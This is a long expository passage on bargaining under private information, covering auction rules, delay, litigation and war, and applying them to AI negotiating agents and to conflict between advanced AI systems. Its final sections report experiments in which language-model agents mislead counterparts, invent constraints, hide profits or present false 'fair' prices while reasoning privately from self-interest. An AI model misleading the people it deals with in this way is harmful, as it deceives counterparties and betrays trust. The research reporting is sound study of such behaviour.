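**Outside money** would also recover the lost trades, and a platform could raise it from its own members in advance. Under the sponsored rules described earlier, each side's price is the other side's report. Each principal gains about $167 per meeting on average, and the sponsor loses the same amount. If each principal paid a fee of $83 per meeting, the sponsor would break even and every worthwhile trade would take place. The principals would keep $83 each on average, compared with $70 in the double auction.

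A workshop that already knows its limit is below about $408 expects to gain less than the fee, so it would stay out. The platform therefore has to sign principals up before they know their limits, perhaps for a year of purchases, and hold them to the contract. This in effect drops the assumption that each type can walk away. Agents that can message each other freely could also easily collude. If the workshop's agent reports $1,000 and the owner's agent reports $0, the workshop pays nothing, the owner receives $1,000 from the platform, and the two can share the money afterwards.

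**Divided ownership** drops the assumption that one side owns the whole good. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that if partners own similar enough shares of an asset, some rules always pass it to the partner who values it most, without outside money and without any partner expecting to lose. A partner does not yet know whether he will buy or sell, so his temptation to understate his value as a buyer and his temptation to overstate it as a seller partly cancel.

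Suppose two workshops own a lathe equally, and each values the whole machine at anything from $0 to $1,000. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half of the average bid. In equilibrium, a workshop with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/6, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Since both use the same formula, the workshop with the higher value always wins. If their values are $600 and $400, they bid $567 and $433, and the first buys the second's half for $250. A separate buyer and seller with those values failed to trade in the double auction.

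The shares can be quite unequal. If one partner owns a share *r*, the rents needed for honesty are 1/12 + (*r* − 1/2)², and the gains are 1/6. The gains cover the rents as long as *r* is between about 21% and 79%. Loertscher and Marx add that partners whose ranges overlap also need equal bargaining power. A platform cannot turn a stranger's lathe into joint property, but it could give agents equal shares of something it allocates itself, such as computing time or delivery slots, and let them trade. It would lose the revenue from selling the whole amount itself.

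**Correlated limits** let a platform check one side's report against the other's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how to do this with side bets. Suppose the seller's cost is low 80% of the time when the buyer's limit is low, but only 20% of the time when his limit is high. Any buyer who claims a low limit must accept a bet that pays him $25 if the seller reports a low cost and costs him $100 if she reports a high one. On average, an honest buyer breaks even, while a buyer hiding a high limit loses $75.

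Weak correlation requires very large bets. If the two percentages were 51 and 49, the same deterrent would require a bet that wins about $1,840 or loses about $1,910, for a lathe worth at most $1,000. The platform would need very good estimates of the correlation, large deposits, and principals who do not mind the risk. It would also have to take the other side of the bets. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports that if the buyer and seller can pay only each other, no incentive-compatible rules guarantee any fixed share of first-best gains for all correlated limits, so the one-half guarantee no longer holds.

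Having many buyers and sellers of the same good prevents most of the loss. Suppose five workshops would pay up to $1,000, $900, $800, $700 and $600 for identical lathes, and five owners would accept $300, $400, $500, $650 and $900. Pairing the highest value with the lowest cost, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, gives four worthwhile trades. Under Preston McAfee's trade-reduction rule, the platform cancels the least valuable of these, between the $700 workshop and the $650 owner, and uses their limits as prices. The other three workshops pay $700 each, and the three cheapest owners receive $650 each. Their own reports don't set their prices, so none of them gains by misreporting. The three trades produce total gains of $1,500, of which the platform keeps $150. The cancelled trade would have added $50.

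With *k* worthwhile trades, this rule secures at least 1 − 1/*k* of first-best gains, so ten trades guarantee 90%. More traders do not help if each buyer wants something that only one seller has. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) finds that one half is still the best general guarantee in markets with many traders, since a lone pair is one of the possible cases. But for standard goods, this is probably the easiest remedy for a platform for AI agents to offer, since it can gather offers from thousands of agents and clear them in batches. The drawbacks are the wait for each batch and the loss from treating goods as identical when they differ.

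### When everyone has a veto

More traders help because each is replaceable, but when a deal needs everyone's consent, more people make it harder to reach. Suppose a developer would gain $600,000 from a building that needs the consent of ten homeowners. Each homeowner has a private minimum payment, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The ten minimums add up to $500,000 on average, and in 86% of cases they add up to less than $600,000, which makes the building worthwhile.

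The earlier accounting of rents shows how often the homeowners can agree. A homeowner with minimum *c* has a virtual cost of 2*c*. Over the cases in which the building goes ahead, the ten virtual costs can total at most $600,000 on average, so the minimums can total at most $300,000 on average. Totals that low are rare, so even if the rules approve only the cases with the lowest totals, the building can go ahead at most 3.4% of the time. With two homeowners and a gain of $120,000, the building would be worthwhile in 68% of cases and possible in 40.5%. With one homeowner and a gain of $60,000, a price of $60,000 secures every worthwhile deal.

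George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version of this result in 1990. As the group grows, the probability of agreement under any voluntary rules without outside money falls towards zero, even if agreement is almost certainly worthwhile. In the example, this happens whenever the developer's gain per home stays below $100,000. One homeowner among hundreds hardly affects whether the building goes ahead, so she risks very little by claiming that her minimum price is the highest possible. To get homeowners to report their true minimums, the developer would have to pay almost every one of them close to $100,000.

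Krier proposes his bargaining club for cases such as a developer wanting to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Software combines the minimum payments the homeowners say they would accept into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that homeowners do best to report their true minimums, because overstating them might prevent the deal and would not increase their payment, since everyone receives the same clearing price.

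Whether homeowners gain by overstating their minimums depends on how the software sets the price, which Krier does not specify. If all ten receive the same payment, it must at least equal the highest minimum. If the software uses the highest reported minimum, the homeowner who reports it sets her own price. Suppose her true minimum is $40,000 and she knows the developer can pay $60,000 per home. She gains by claiming $60,000, and the deal still goes through. If the software instead pays each homeowner the amount she entered, entering a higher amount directly raises her payment. Homeowners gain nothing by overstating if the software ignores their reports when it sets the price, for example at $60,000 per home. But then the deal requires all ten minimums to be below $60,000, which happens in only 0.6% of cases. A better formula could raise that share, but the 3.4% ceiling applies to every formula.

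Krier expects some holdouts and suggests two remedies. Owners who claim very high values would pay a regular fee proportional to the claim, and any coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate others for their losses. Both could help by making refusal expensive. If homeowners could not refuse at all, the developer could pay each of them $55,000 and still make $50,000. They would gain $5,000 each on average, but 45% of them would receive less than their minimum. Such a rule is close to compulsory purchase and hard to reconcile with Krier's description of a club that works "without surrendering property rights".

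His claim about honesty does hold if the developer can do without some of the owners. Suppose it needs any ten of twenty similar plots, and the software buys from the ten owners with the lowest minimums, paying each of them the eleventh-lowest minimum. None of the ten sets the price, so they can't do better by lying, and the price averages about $52,400 a plot, which the developer can afford. But this doesn't help with an ugly building, because the developer can't choose which neighbours will have to look at it.

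## How delay and disputes reveal types, and what they cost

Even with one buyer and one seller, reaching the second best requires someone who can forbid a deal that both sides want. In the double auction with limits between $0 and $1,000, the rules can prevent a trade even when the two bids show that it is worthwhile. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, object that real bargainers may be unable to give up gains they know about. If another message costs almost nothing, the two agents will try again, and each will hold back in the first attempt because it expects a second.

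Agents that keep bargaining can turn failed trades into late ones, but the theorem still limits their total gains. Ausubel and colleagues show that if both sides discount later gains at the same rate, the earlier accounting still applies, except that a deal struck when only 80% of its value is left counts as a trade that happens with probability 80%. In the example, delay and failure together still destroy at least 5/32 of the gains on average.

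### How a falling price separates buyers

Suppose everyone knows that an owner would sell her lathe for as little as $200. The most a workshop would pay for it is $1,000 with probability 60% and $600 with probability 40%, and only the workshop's agent knows which. The owner's agent makes all the offers.

If that agent could commit to never changing its price, it would ask $1,000. The owner would gain $800 in six meetings out of ten, or $480 on average, and a workshop with the lower limit would never get the lathe. If the agent cannot commit and only high-limit workshops accept $1,000, it can infer from a refusal that the limit is $600, and its best move is to ask $600 next. A workshop with a limit of $1,000 can foresee this, so it refuses the first price too.

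Suppose each round of waiting reduces what both sides stand to gain by 10%. A high-limit workshop that buys at $600 in the next round gains $400, which is worth $360 to it now. It will therefore pay up to $640 today, since that price also leaves it a gain of $360. The owner's agent asks $640 in the first round and $600 in the second. High-limit workshops buy at once and the others wait a round, because a buyer with more to gain loses more by waiting.

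The owner makes $408 on average, only $8 more than if her agent had asked $600 at the start. The delay destroys $40 in four meetings out of ten, or $16 on average, which is twice what she gains from screening. The high-limit workshops pay for both the loss and her gain.

### The Coase conjecture

If the agents exchange offers ten times as fast, so that a round of waiting costs 1%, the first price falls to $604, the owner's advantage from screening shrinks to 80 cents, and the expected loss from delay is $1.60. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its monopoly power if it could change its price often enough, since buyers would wait for the next cut. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, which is separate from the Coase theorem about bargaining over pollution. They have since proved it for a seller whose cost is known and lies clearly below every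 value the buyer might have. In that case, as the time between offers shrinks, the first price approaches the lowest possible buyer value, and trade happens almost at once.

The offers don't have to be very frequent. Suppose the lathe is worth nothing to its owner, the workshop's limit is anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and the interest rate is 10% a year. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that a seller who makes weekly offers opens at 4.2% of the highest possible value, or $42, and one who makes daily offers opens at about $16. By the same formula, an agent that made an offer every minute would open at 44 cents. This second example is less secure than the first, because the lowest buyer value no longer exceeds the seller's cost. It holds only if the buyer's answer depends on the current price and not on the history of offers. In other equilibria, trade is slow and the seller keeps a substantial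 share.

Fast AI agents ought therefore to do well when only one side's limit is private. But the seller loses from this, so it would rather have an agent that cannot lower its price. Software may make such an agent easier to build, for instance by fixing its instructions so that the seller cannot change them later. Tools that make an agent's promises credible can therefore make this kind of bargaining worse. With a $1,000 price that nobody can revise, the workshop with a limit of $600 never buys, and the expected loss is $160 per meeting instead of $16.

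Letting the workshop's agent make counteroffers may change little, because a serious one would reveal that the workshop is keen to buy, and the owner's agent would then hold out for more. Ausubel and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, the buyer's side never makes a serious counteroffer if offers follow each other quickly enough. In the example with limits between $0 and $1,000, offers less than 21 months apart are quick enough. If the workshop's agent makes all the offers instead, it offers the owner her known cost and they trade immediately.

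### Why delay persists when both limits are private

The high-limit workshop waits for a lower price because it knows that the owner can afford to come down. If her cost is also private, a high price might mean that she is bluffing or that the lathe really is worth that much to her. If she isn't bluffing, she can convince the workshop only by doing something that wouldn't be worthwhile for a low-cost owner, such as letting time pass.

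Peter Cramton modelled this in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992). Both sides have private limits, and either can make an offer or wait. A party that expects large gains is more impatient and concedes earlier, so a long silence suggests a strong bargaining position. In the equilibrium he constructs, every worthwhile trade eventually takes place, but only after a delay that reduces its value. If the workshop has a limit of $600 and the owner has a limit of $400, they trade, which they would never do in the double auction. However, trades with larger gains also start late. Agents would also find the strategies hard to work out, since a closed formula exists only for evenly spread limits, according to Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023).

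Bargaining may be delayed even when each side can predict the other's limit well. Tsoy (2014), in *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Private Correlated Values*, studied buyers and sellers whose values are correlated, so each side can estimate the other's value from its own. He found equilibria in which both sides keep screening each other, with inefficient delay, even as the correlation becomes nearly perfect. With complete information, they would agree at once. He did not show that bargainers must end up in these equilibria, only that they can.

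In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, which Ausubel and colleagues describe, a bargainer who rejects an offer can also cut off all communication for as long as it chooses. In the earlier example, the owner has a known cost of $200. If high-limit workshops are common, and two parties who knew each other's limits would split the gains about equally, the owner asks $600. A workshop with a limit of $1,000 accepts and gains $400. One with a limit of $600 goes silent until a third of the gains are lost to delay, then offers $400, which the owner accepts. If the silence were shorter, the high-limit workshop would imitate it. With a silence this long, imitating would leave the high-limit workshop two-thirds of the $600 it would gain by buying at $400. That is $400, no more than it gets by accepting at once.

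As soon as the workshop goes silent, the owner knows the workshop's limit, and both sides would be better off trading immediately at $400. But if they could resume talks early, silence would reveal nothing about that limit. A person would find it hard to stay silent until a fixed date, but an AI agent could do it easily if its principal can switch it off until then.

Trade can be delayed even when offers come very quickly and only the seller has private information, if that information is about the quality of what she is selling. Suppose 60% of lathes have a hidden fault. A faulty lathe is worth nothing to its owner and $500 to a workshop, while a sound one is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,200 to a workshop. Every trade is worthwhile, but the average lathe is worth only $780 to a workshop, so the workshop's agent won't pay the $1,000 needed for every owner to sell. A result by Raymond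 Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang gives the outcome when the workshop makes the offers and the time between them approaches zero. Of all owners, 44% sell faulty lathes at once for $250. The rest, including some owners of faulty lathes, sell for $1,000 after a wait that destroys three-quarters of the value of their trades. On average, $120 of the $380 in possible gains is lost.

### A lawsuit as a screen

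Parties to a lawsuit who don't settle face a costly trial. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) showed how private information can keep them from settling. A small example in the spirit of that model shows what a trial costs and who would gain from avoiding it.

A plaintiff's claim is worth $100,000 with probability *q* and $40,000 otherwise. She knows which, but the defendant doesn't. A trial would reveal the claim's value and cost each side $10,000. A strong plaintiff would therefore net $90,000 from a trial and a weak one $30,000, and each accepts any settlement that pays at least that much. The defendant can make one final offer.

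Only two offers make sense. If he offers $90,000, every plaintiff accepts and there are no trials. If he offers $30,000, weak plaintiffs accept and strong ones go to court, where they cost him $110,000 including his own expenses. In thousands of dollars, his expected cost with the low offer is

110*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 80*q*,

which is less than 90 when *q* is below 3/4. In that range he makes the low offer, a trial takes place with probability *q*, and the expected dispute cost is 20*q*. If half of all plaintiffs are strong, half of the cases go to trial, at an average cost of $10,000 per case.

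Suppose the plaintiff's type could be verified before the offer. The defendant would then offer strong plaintiffs $90,000 and weak ones $30,000, and all of them would accept. His expected cost, in thousands of dollars, would be 30 + 60*q*. This saves him 20*q*, the entire expected cost of disputes, while both types of plaintiff end up with the same amount as before. A strong plaintiff therefore has no reason to pay for verification, even though hers is the case it keeps out of court. She would gain only if she had enough bargaining power to claim part of the $20,000 that a trial wastes.

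When *q* is above 3/4, verification saves no real costs, because the defendant was already offering everyone $90,000 and no cases went to trial. If 90% of plaintiffs are strong, verification lowers his average cost from $90,000 to $84,000, but the whole $6,000 comes from paying each weak plaintiff $60,000 less. The defendant's savings therefore don't show whether a verification scheme reduced real costs, but the change in the number of trials would.

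Making trials cheaper can increase the loss. Suppose 80% of plaintiffs are strong. When a trial costs each side $10,000, the defendant settles with everyone. If AI agents cut that to $5,000 a side, settling with everyone costs him $95,000, while offering $35,000 and going to trial against the strong plaintiffs costs $91,000 on average. He now makes the low offer, and the expected dispute cost rises from zero to $8,000. The loss becomes small again only when trials cost almost nothing. Cheaper legal work is one of the main benefits that optimists expect from AI agents, but it can lead to more litigation because it makes a low offer less risky.

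In this example, only strong claims reach court. An agent trained on court records could easily conclude that most claims are strong, and settle too generously. The dispute cost calculated here leaves out benefits that trials can have outside the dispute, such as setting precedents or making people more careful.

### Why rational states fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked the same question about war. In his example, two states contest $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and any split from $31 to $69 is better for both. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p* and the states' war costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the prize, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between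 *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range exists as long as war costs anything, the states don't enjoy gambling and they can divide the prize. To explain war between rational states, one has to explain why they fail to agree on a split in this range.

If each side were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no split would satisfy both. But two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from something that one of them knows and the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing that information, so the fact that both expected to win doesn't fully explain why they fought. Fearon's main question is what stops them from sharing it.

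His first answer is that each side has reason to misrepresent what it knows. Suppose war would cost A $20 and would cost B either $10 or $40, and only B knows which. To avoid war, B would give up $60 if its cost is low and $90 if it is high. If there is a 40% chance that B's cost is low, A earns $66 on average by demanding $90, including the cases that end in war, and $60 by demanding $60. So A demands $90 and runs a 40% risk of war, much as the defendant ran the risk of a trial. A ignores any announcement by B that war would cost it little, because the announcement is only cheap talk.

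States can show resolve more convincingly by mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' reputations at home than by words alone. Such an action is informative only if a less resolute state would hesitate to take it, and the actions that meet this condition are often ones that could start a war. Fearon concludes that such signals don't in general remove the risk of war and may even increase it.

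He gives the example of the July 1914 crisis, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and even if Japan could have proved everything it said, explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

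Fearon's second explanation works even if neither side has secrets. In a simplified version of his model, two states divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. The declining state would win a war with probability 70% now but only 30% next year. War costs each side $20, and the winner of a war this year takes the money in both years, so the declining state expects $120 from fighting now. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most $110, because its rival can give it no more than $100 this year and next year will leave it only the $10 it could then gain by fighting. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining state $130 of the $200, but it attacks because the rising state cannot bind itself to honour such a deal once it is stronger.

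A third possibility is that the states cannot divide the prize, as in a dispute over who should take a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing because states can usually pay each other, link the issue to others, or take turns. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* still lists it, along with power shifts and private information, among the factors that could make AI agents fight instead of negotiate.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly chance. The settlement example has the same limitation. It gives the probability of a trial, but the defendant can't tell from the available information which plaintiff will refuse to settle.

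### What disclosure would leave unsolved between AI systems

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with broadly human abilities or better. They ask whether such systems would be clever enough to avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off. The part of their work that extends Fearon's classification is by Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

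Private information is the cause of bargaining failure that AI systems might do the most to reduce. They might let others inspect copies of themselves, or reveal a secret only after the other side has committed to an agreement. But Clifton gives reasons why they might not manage this in time. Systems might become able to do great damage before they can make themselves transparent. A developer that spent months on a more transparent successor could fall behind a rival that did not. And a very complex system's willingness to fight may have no short description that another system could check.

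Bargaining can still fail after both sides disclose their private information. One reason is that they may be unable to commit to an agreement, as in the example of the declining state, where each side already knew everything about the other. AI systems might solve this by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems are especially likely between AI systems and people, as are information failures, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

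Stronger powers of commitment create another problem, which Clifton calls incompatible commitments. In the workshop example, suppose that the workshop's limit of $1,000 and the owner's limit of $700 are both public. Before they meet, each side can irrevocably program its agent to insist on $250 of the $300 gains. If only one does so, the other agent gives in and takes $50. If neither does, they split the gains equally, and if both do, there is no deal. A principal does better by insisting if it thinks the other side will insist with a probability below two-thirds. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each insists two-thirds of the time, so four meetings in nine end without a trade even though both sides know each other's limits.

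Clifton suggests that agents could attach a fallback to their commitments, so that if their demands clash, they move to a second bargaining procedure agreed in advance. But he doubts that small improvements in commitment or disclosure would always help. An agent whose threats become more credible may make more of them, and some of those will end in conflict. His list of causes rests on an informal argument about perfectly rational agents, and he sets aside a few cases he considers implausible. Readers can use the list to match remedies to causes, but not to estimate how often each cause would occur.

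The remaining cause is the agents' preferences. A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as a gain, so it loses less from conflict and prefers fewer settlements to fighting. An unforgiving agent would rather keep punishing the other side than accept terms it dislikes. Revealing these preferences to the other side does not change them. Clifton thinks that agents not designed to have these preferences could acquire them in training. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by giving up some of its own gains to destroy more of the other side's.

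## What language-model agents do in experiments with private limits

Judging how well AI agents bargain requires knowing the second best for the limits they were given, which is the largest share of the first-best gains that any rules could secure when limits are private. Suppose researchers let two agents bargain over a lathe many times, with both limits drawn evenly from $0 to $1,000, and the agents secure 75% of the first-best gains. The second best here is about 84%, so about 16 points of the loss are unavoidable when limits are private, and only the other nine or so come from how the agents bargained.

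Agents can waste value by breaking off talks when a deal was possible, by haggling for too long, or by selling to a buyer who values the good less than its owner does. They can also agree to poor terms. In the sale of a single lathe, the only term is the price, which just shifts money between buyer and seller. But when a contract also sets a quantity or a delivery date, the parties may sign one that is worth less in total than another they could have signed, a loss that the agreement rate does not measure.

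### A supply contract with secret demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a shop's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate how many units the shop will order and what it will pay in total. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60 in the shop. Only the shop's agent knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the supplier's agent considers the two equally likely. The agents alternate offers, with short messages, for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduces a deal's value to a party by 10% to 60%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers gave the agents all the formulas but no strategy. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and in the main experiment each model bargained with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total.

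The benchmark is an equilibrium of the same game with fully rational players. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts its offer at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals its type and the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average. The players secure practically all the gains before accounting for delay, and 96.4% after. Secrecy reduces the gains so little here because only one side has a secret and some trade is always worthwhile.

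The language models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the first-best gains before counting delay. The researchers divided the remaining 4.56 percentage points as follows.

| Negotiations | Failed talks | Loss-making deals | Poor terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.11 | 0.56 | 2.89 | 4.56 |
| Providers' strongest models | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Middle models | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
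| Older models | 3.19 | 1.65 | 4.13 | 8.98 |
| High-demand buyers | 0.46 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 4.87 |
| Low-demand buyers | 1.76 | 0.71 | 1.78 | 4.25 |

The benchmark players lose almost nothing before delay, so nearly all of the 4.56-point loss comes from the agents' own play. The strongest models had already removed three-quarters of this loss.

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, and after counting the wait they kept only 66.2% of the first-best gains. Out of every $100 of those gains, they lost about $4.60 to the causes in the table and another $29.20 to delay. The benchmark players, who also had private limits, lost only $3.60, all of it to delay. The agents could therefore have avoided at least $30.20 of their $33.80 loss.

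The importance of the delay figure depends on how much value each round of bargaining loses in practice. Language models exchange offers in seconds, and few firms lose 10% of a contract's value in that time. But two extra rounds could matter a great deal in a firm where a manager must approve every offer. The researchers call the discounting a stress test. When they removed it from the instructions, the average rose from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, while the gains before delay did not change significantly.

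The strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the older ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max secured 98.7% of the gains before counting delay but only 50.8% afterwards. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached agreement sooner when it could reason more before each move, so some of the delay probably occurs because good offers are hard to work out.

### Loss-making deals and orders that are too small

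In 6.5% of the agreements, one side accepted a contract it should have expected to lose money on, despite instructions to refuse such contracts. Most of these cases came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its agreements) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The strongest models had no such agreements.

These deals hurt the principals far more than they reduce total gains. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units, saying this left "a small profit margin", but the shop could expect to earn only about $2,161 from selling them, a loss of $239. Because 40 units was the right quantity, the contract still produced the full $961 of gains, but the supplier received all of that plus the shop's $239. A program that checks each contract against the principal's expected profit could block such a deal. However, if the two sides then failed to agree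 on a better price, both would miss out on the gains from trade.

When the terms of a deal were poor, it was mainly because the quantity was wrong. High-demand buyers should order 80 units, but 39% of them ordered at least 5% too few, and one in eight ordered at least 20% too few. Ordering 64 units, which is 20% too few, lowers the expected gains from about $2,161 to $1,906.

Some of these buyers were probably hiding their demand. A buyer who orders little looks like a low-demand buyer, from whom the seller can't extract as much. Secrecy creates this motive, but the loss is still avoidable, because high-demand buyers order exactly 80 units in the benchmark equilibrium. In theory, high-demand buyers should disguise themselves more often when they lose more by waiting. The agents did the opposite, disguising themselves in 9.2% of their turns when they were the more impatient side and in 17.8%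 when both sides were patient.

### What the agents told each other

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also compares the agents' messages with their private reasoning. A separate language model labelled the buyers' messages, and only 4.0% of those from high-demand buyers claimed or implied low demand. Around half of the messages revealed the buyer's true type, directly or indirectly, and most of the others avoided the subject.

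Softer forms of misdirection were common. In 56.5% of about 13,000 turns, the agent appealed to fairness in its message while reasoning privately from pure self-interest. In 14.1%, it concealed or understated the profit it expected, and in 9.4% it invented a constraint. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory because humans did not verify the labels. An agent that proposes an even split because it expects the other side to accept may also be counted as showing a mismatch between message and reasoning, although it has not deceived anyone about its limit.

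When the agents could exchange only numbers, not messages, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the gains before delay fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Messages apparently helped even though they were only partly honest. The cheap-talk result described earlier doesn't rule this out, because it covers a different game in which the parties mislead whenever it benefits them.

Human bargainers also reached agreement at high rates and with little delay in Davis and Hyndman's (2021) laboratory experiments on supply contracts with private information. Davis and Hyndman attributed this to experience, norms and communication.

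### When a deal may not be worth making

The supply-chain game leaves out the main difficulty in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, that neither side knows whether a worthwhile deal exists. Bergemann and colleagues included this uncertainty in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. They could look up an item's past prices and had ten rounds, with no penalty for delay. In two-thirds of the negotiations, the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's, so a worthwhile deal existed.

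When a trade could benefit both sides, the models usually reached a deal. Average deal rates for buyers ranged from 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.0% for OpenAI's o3. Rates for sellers ranged from 91.7% to 95.6%.

Because the researchers drew the limits from known distributions, it is possible to calculate what fully strategic agents could have achieved. For a Craigslist item posted at $200, the seller's limit was equally likely to be anything from $60 to $90, and the buyer's anything from $40 to $210. By the inequality given earlier, the gap between the two limits must average at least $75 in completed deals, but it averages only about $68 across all worthwhile deals. The best rules therefore give up the deals with gaps below about $14, which make up 11% of worthwhile deals but only about 1% of the gains.

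So strategic agents could close at most 89% of the worthwhile deals on such an item, and fewer on items whose past prices varied less. Most of the models closed more than that, probably because they conceded where a fully strategic agent would have held out. In the earlier experiments, people who talked before bidding also beat the theoretical maximum. The theorem's minimum loss from private information therefore does not apply to agents that bargain less shrewdly than their principals might wish.

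The deal rates don't show how much value the models lost, because a failed deal worth $5 counts the same as one worth $100. If the 6% or so of worthwhile deals that failed were of average value, the models lost about 6% of the gains, which is more than the 1% loss that secrecy makes unavoidable on a $200 Craigslist item. If the failed deals were mostly low in value, the models may have matched or beaten the second best. Splitting the loss by cause would require adding up the gains missed in the failed deals.

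The opposite mistake is to trade when there is nothing to gain. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of the negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. In these sales, the good goes to a buyer with a lower valuation than the seller's. Each seller had access to its own limit and instructions to respect it, so secrecy did not force this loss. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself, the seller never made this mistake.

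### How training moved the deal rate

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two steps. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. This taught them to hold out for better prices, but they usually closed fewer deals as a result. Against GPT-4.1, the larger Qwen3 model closed 97.3% of worthwhile deals as a seller before training and 49.3% afterwards.

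Private information can't explain a fall that large. The tougher seller also left its own principal worse off. It took a bigger share of the gains in the deals it closed, but with half of the deals gone, it captured at most about 34% of the available gains, compared with about 38% before training.

In the second step, the models practised against GPT-4.1 and received rewards based on the outcomes. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99.0%, and its share of the gains fell back to about its starting level. The smaller model also sold at a loss more often. Against o3-mini, which was not used in its training, it did so in 6.5% of the cases where no worthwhile deal was possible, up from 0.25% after the first step. The researchers attribute this to the reward. Its price component was zero whether a model rightly walked away or accepted a losing deal, so the model had little reason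 to learn the difference.

### Bargains that should never fail

The negotiations in *Used Car Salesbots?* are simpler, because the buyer's limit always exceeds the seller's. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. A fixed price of $2.10 would secure every trade, so no trade has to fail because the limits are private. Both agents submit a price and a message in each of up to six rounds. They trade at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the bid reaches the asking price.

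Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods. The researchers varied whether both sides, one side or neither knew the other's exact limit. Hiding the limits made no clear difference to how often the agents traded. Each model had 80 negotiations in each condition, and deal rates ranged from 97.5% (two failures) to 100%.

When only one agent knew both limits, the other agent got most of the gains. The buyer received 58% to 70% when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller received 62% to 68% when only the buyer did. Theory predicts the opposite, that a party who knows the other's limit will take most of the gains. The informed agents conceded to ambitious opening offers from opponents who did not know their limits.

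The informed agents tried to mislead their opponents. In one negotiation, a seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. On a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest), the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Their opponents were slightly too trusting. GPT-5.2 gave all these scores and was also one of the models tested, so small differences between models may not mean much. The more important finding, that the informed agents still did not get the better deal, is based on prices and does not depend on GPT-5.2's scores.

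This changed when the researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to earn as much as possible for one side. Trained as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, the model lowered the price by about 45% of the available gains. One version trained as a seller raised the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money. When the same model was trained to play both sides against itself, total gains fell by up to 14 percentage points. Any deal in this game realises all the gains, so the whole fall came from deals that no longer closed, even though keeping limits private did not make any of these failures unavoidable.

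### People and machines at the same table

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people and with programs written for the task. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. A player who values blue chips at 20 cents can sell them for green chips to a player who values them at 90 cents. Each player makes three proposals, which the other two accept or refuse.

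The researchers recruited 216 people, who played in groups of three and kept part of their winnings. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values its opponents might have, rules out those that conflict with what the opponents accept or refuse, and proposes the trade with the highest expected profit.

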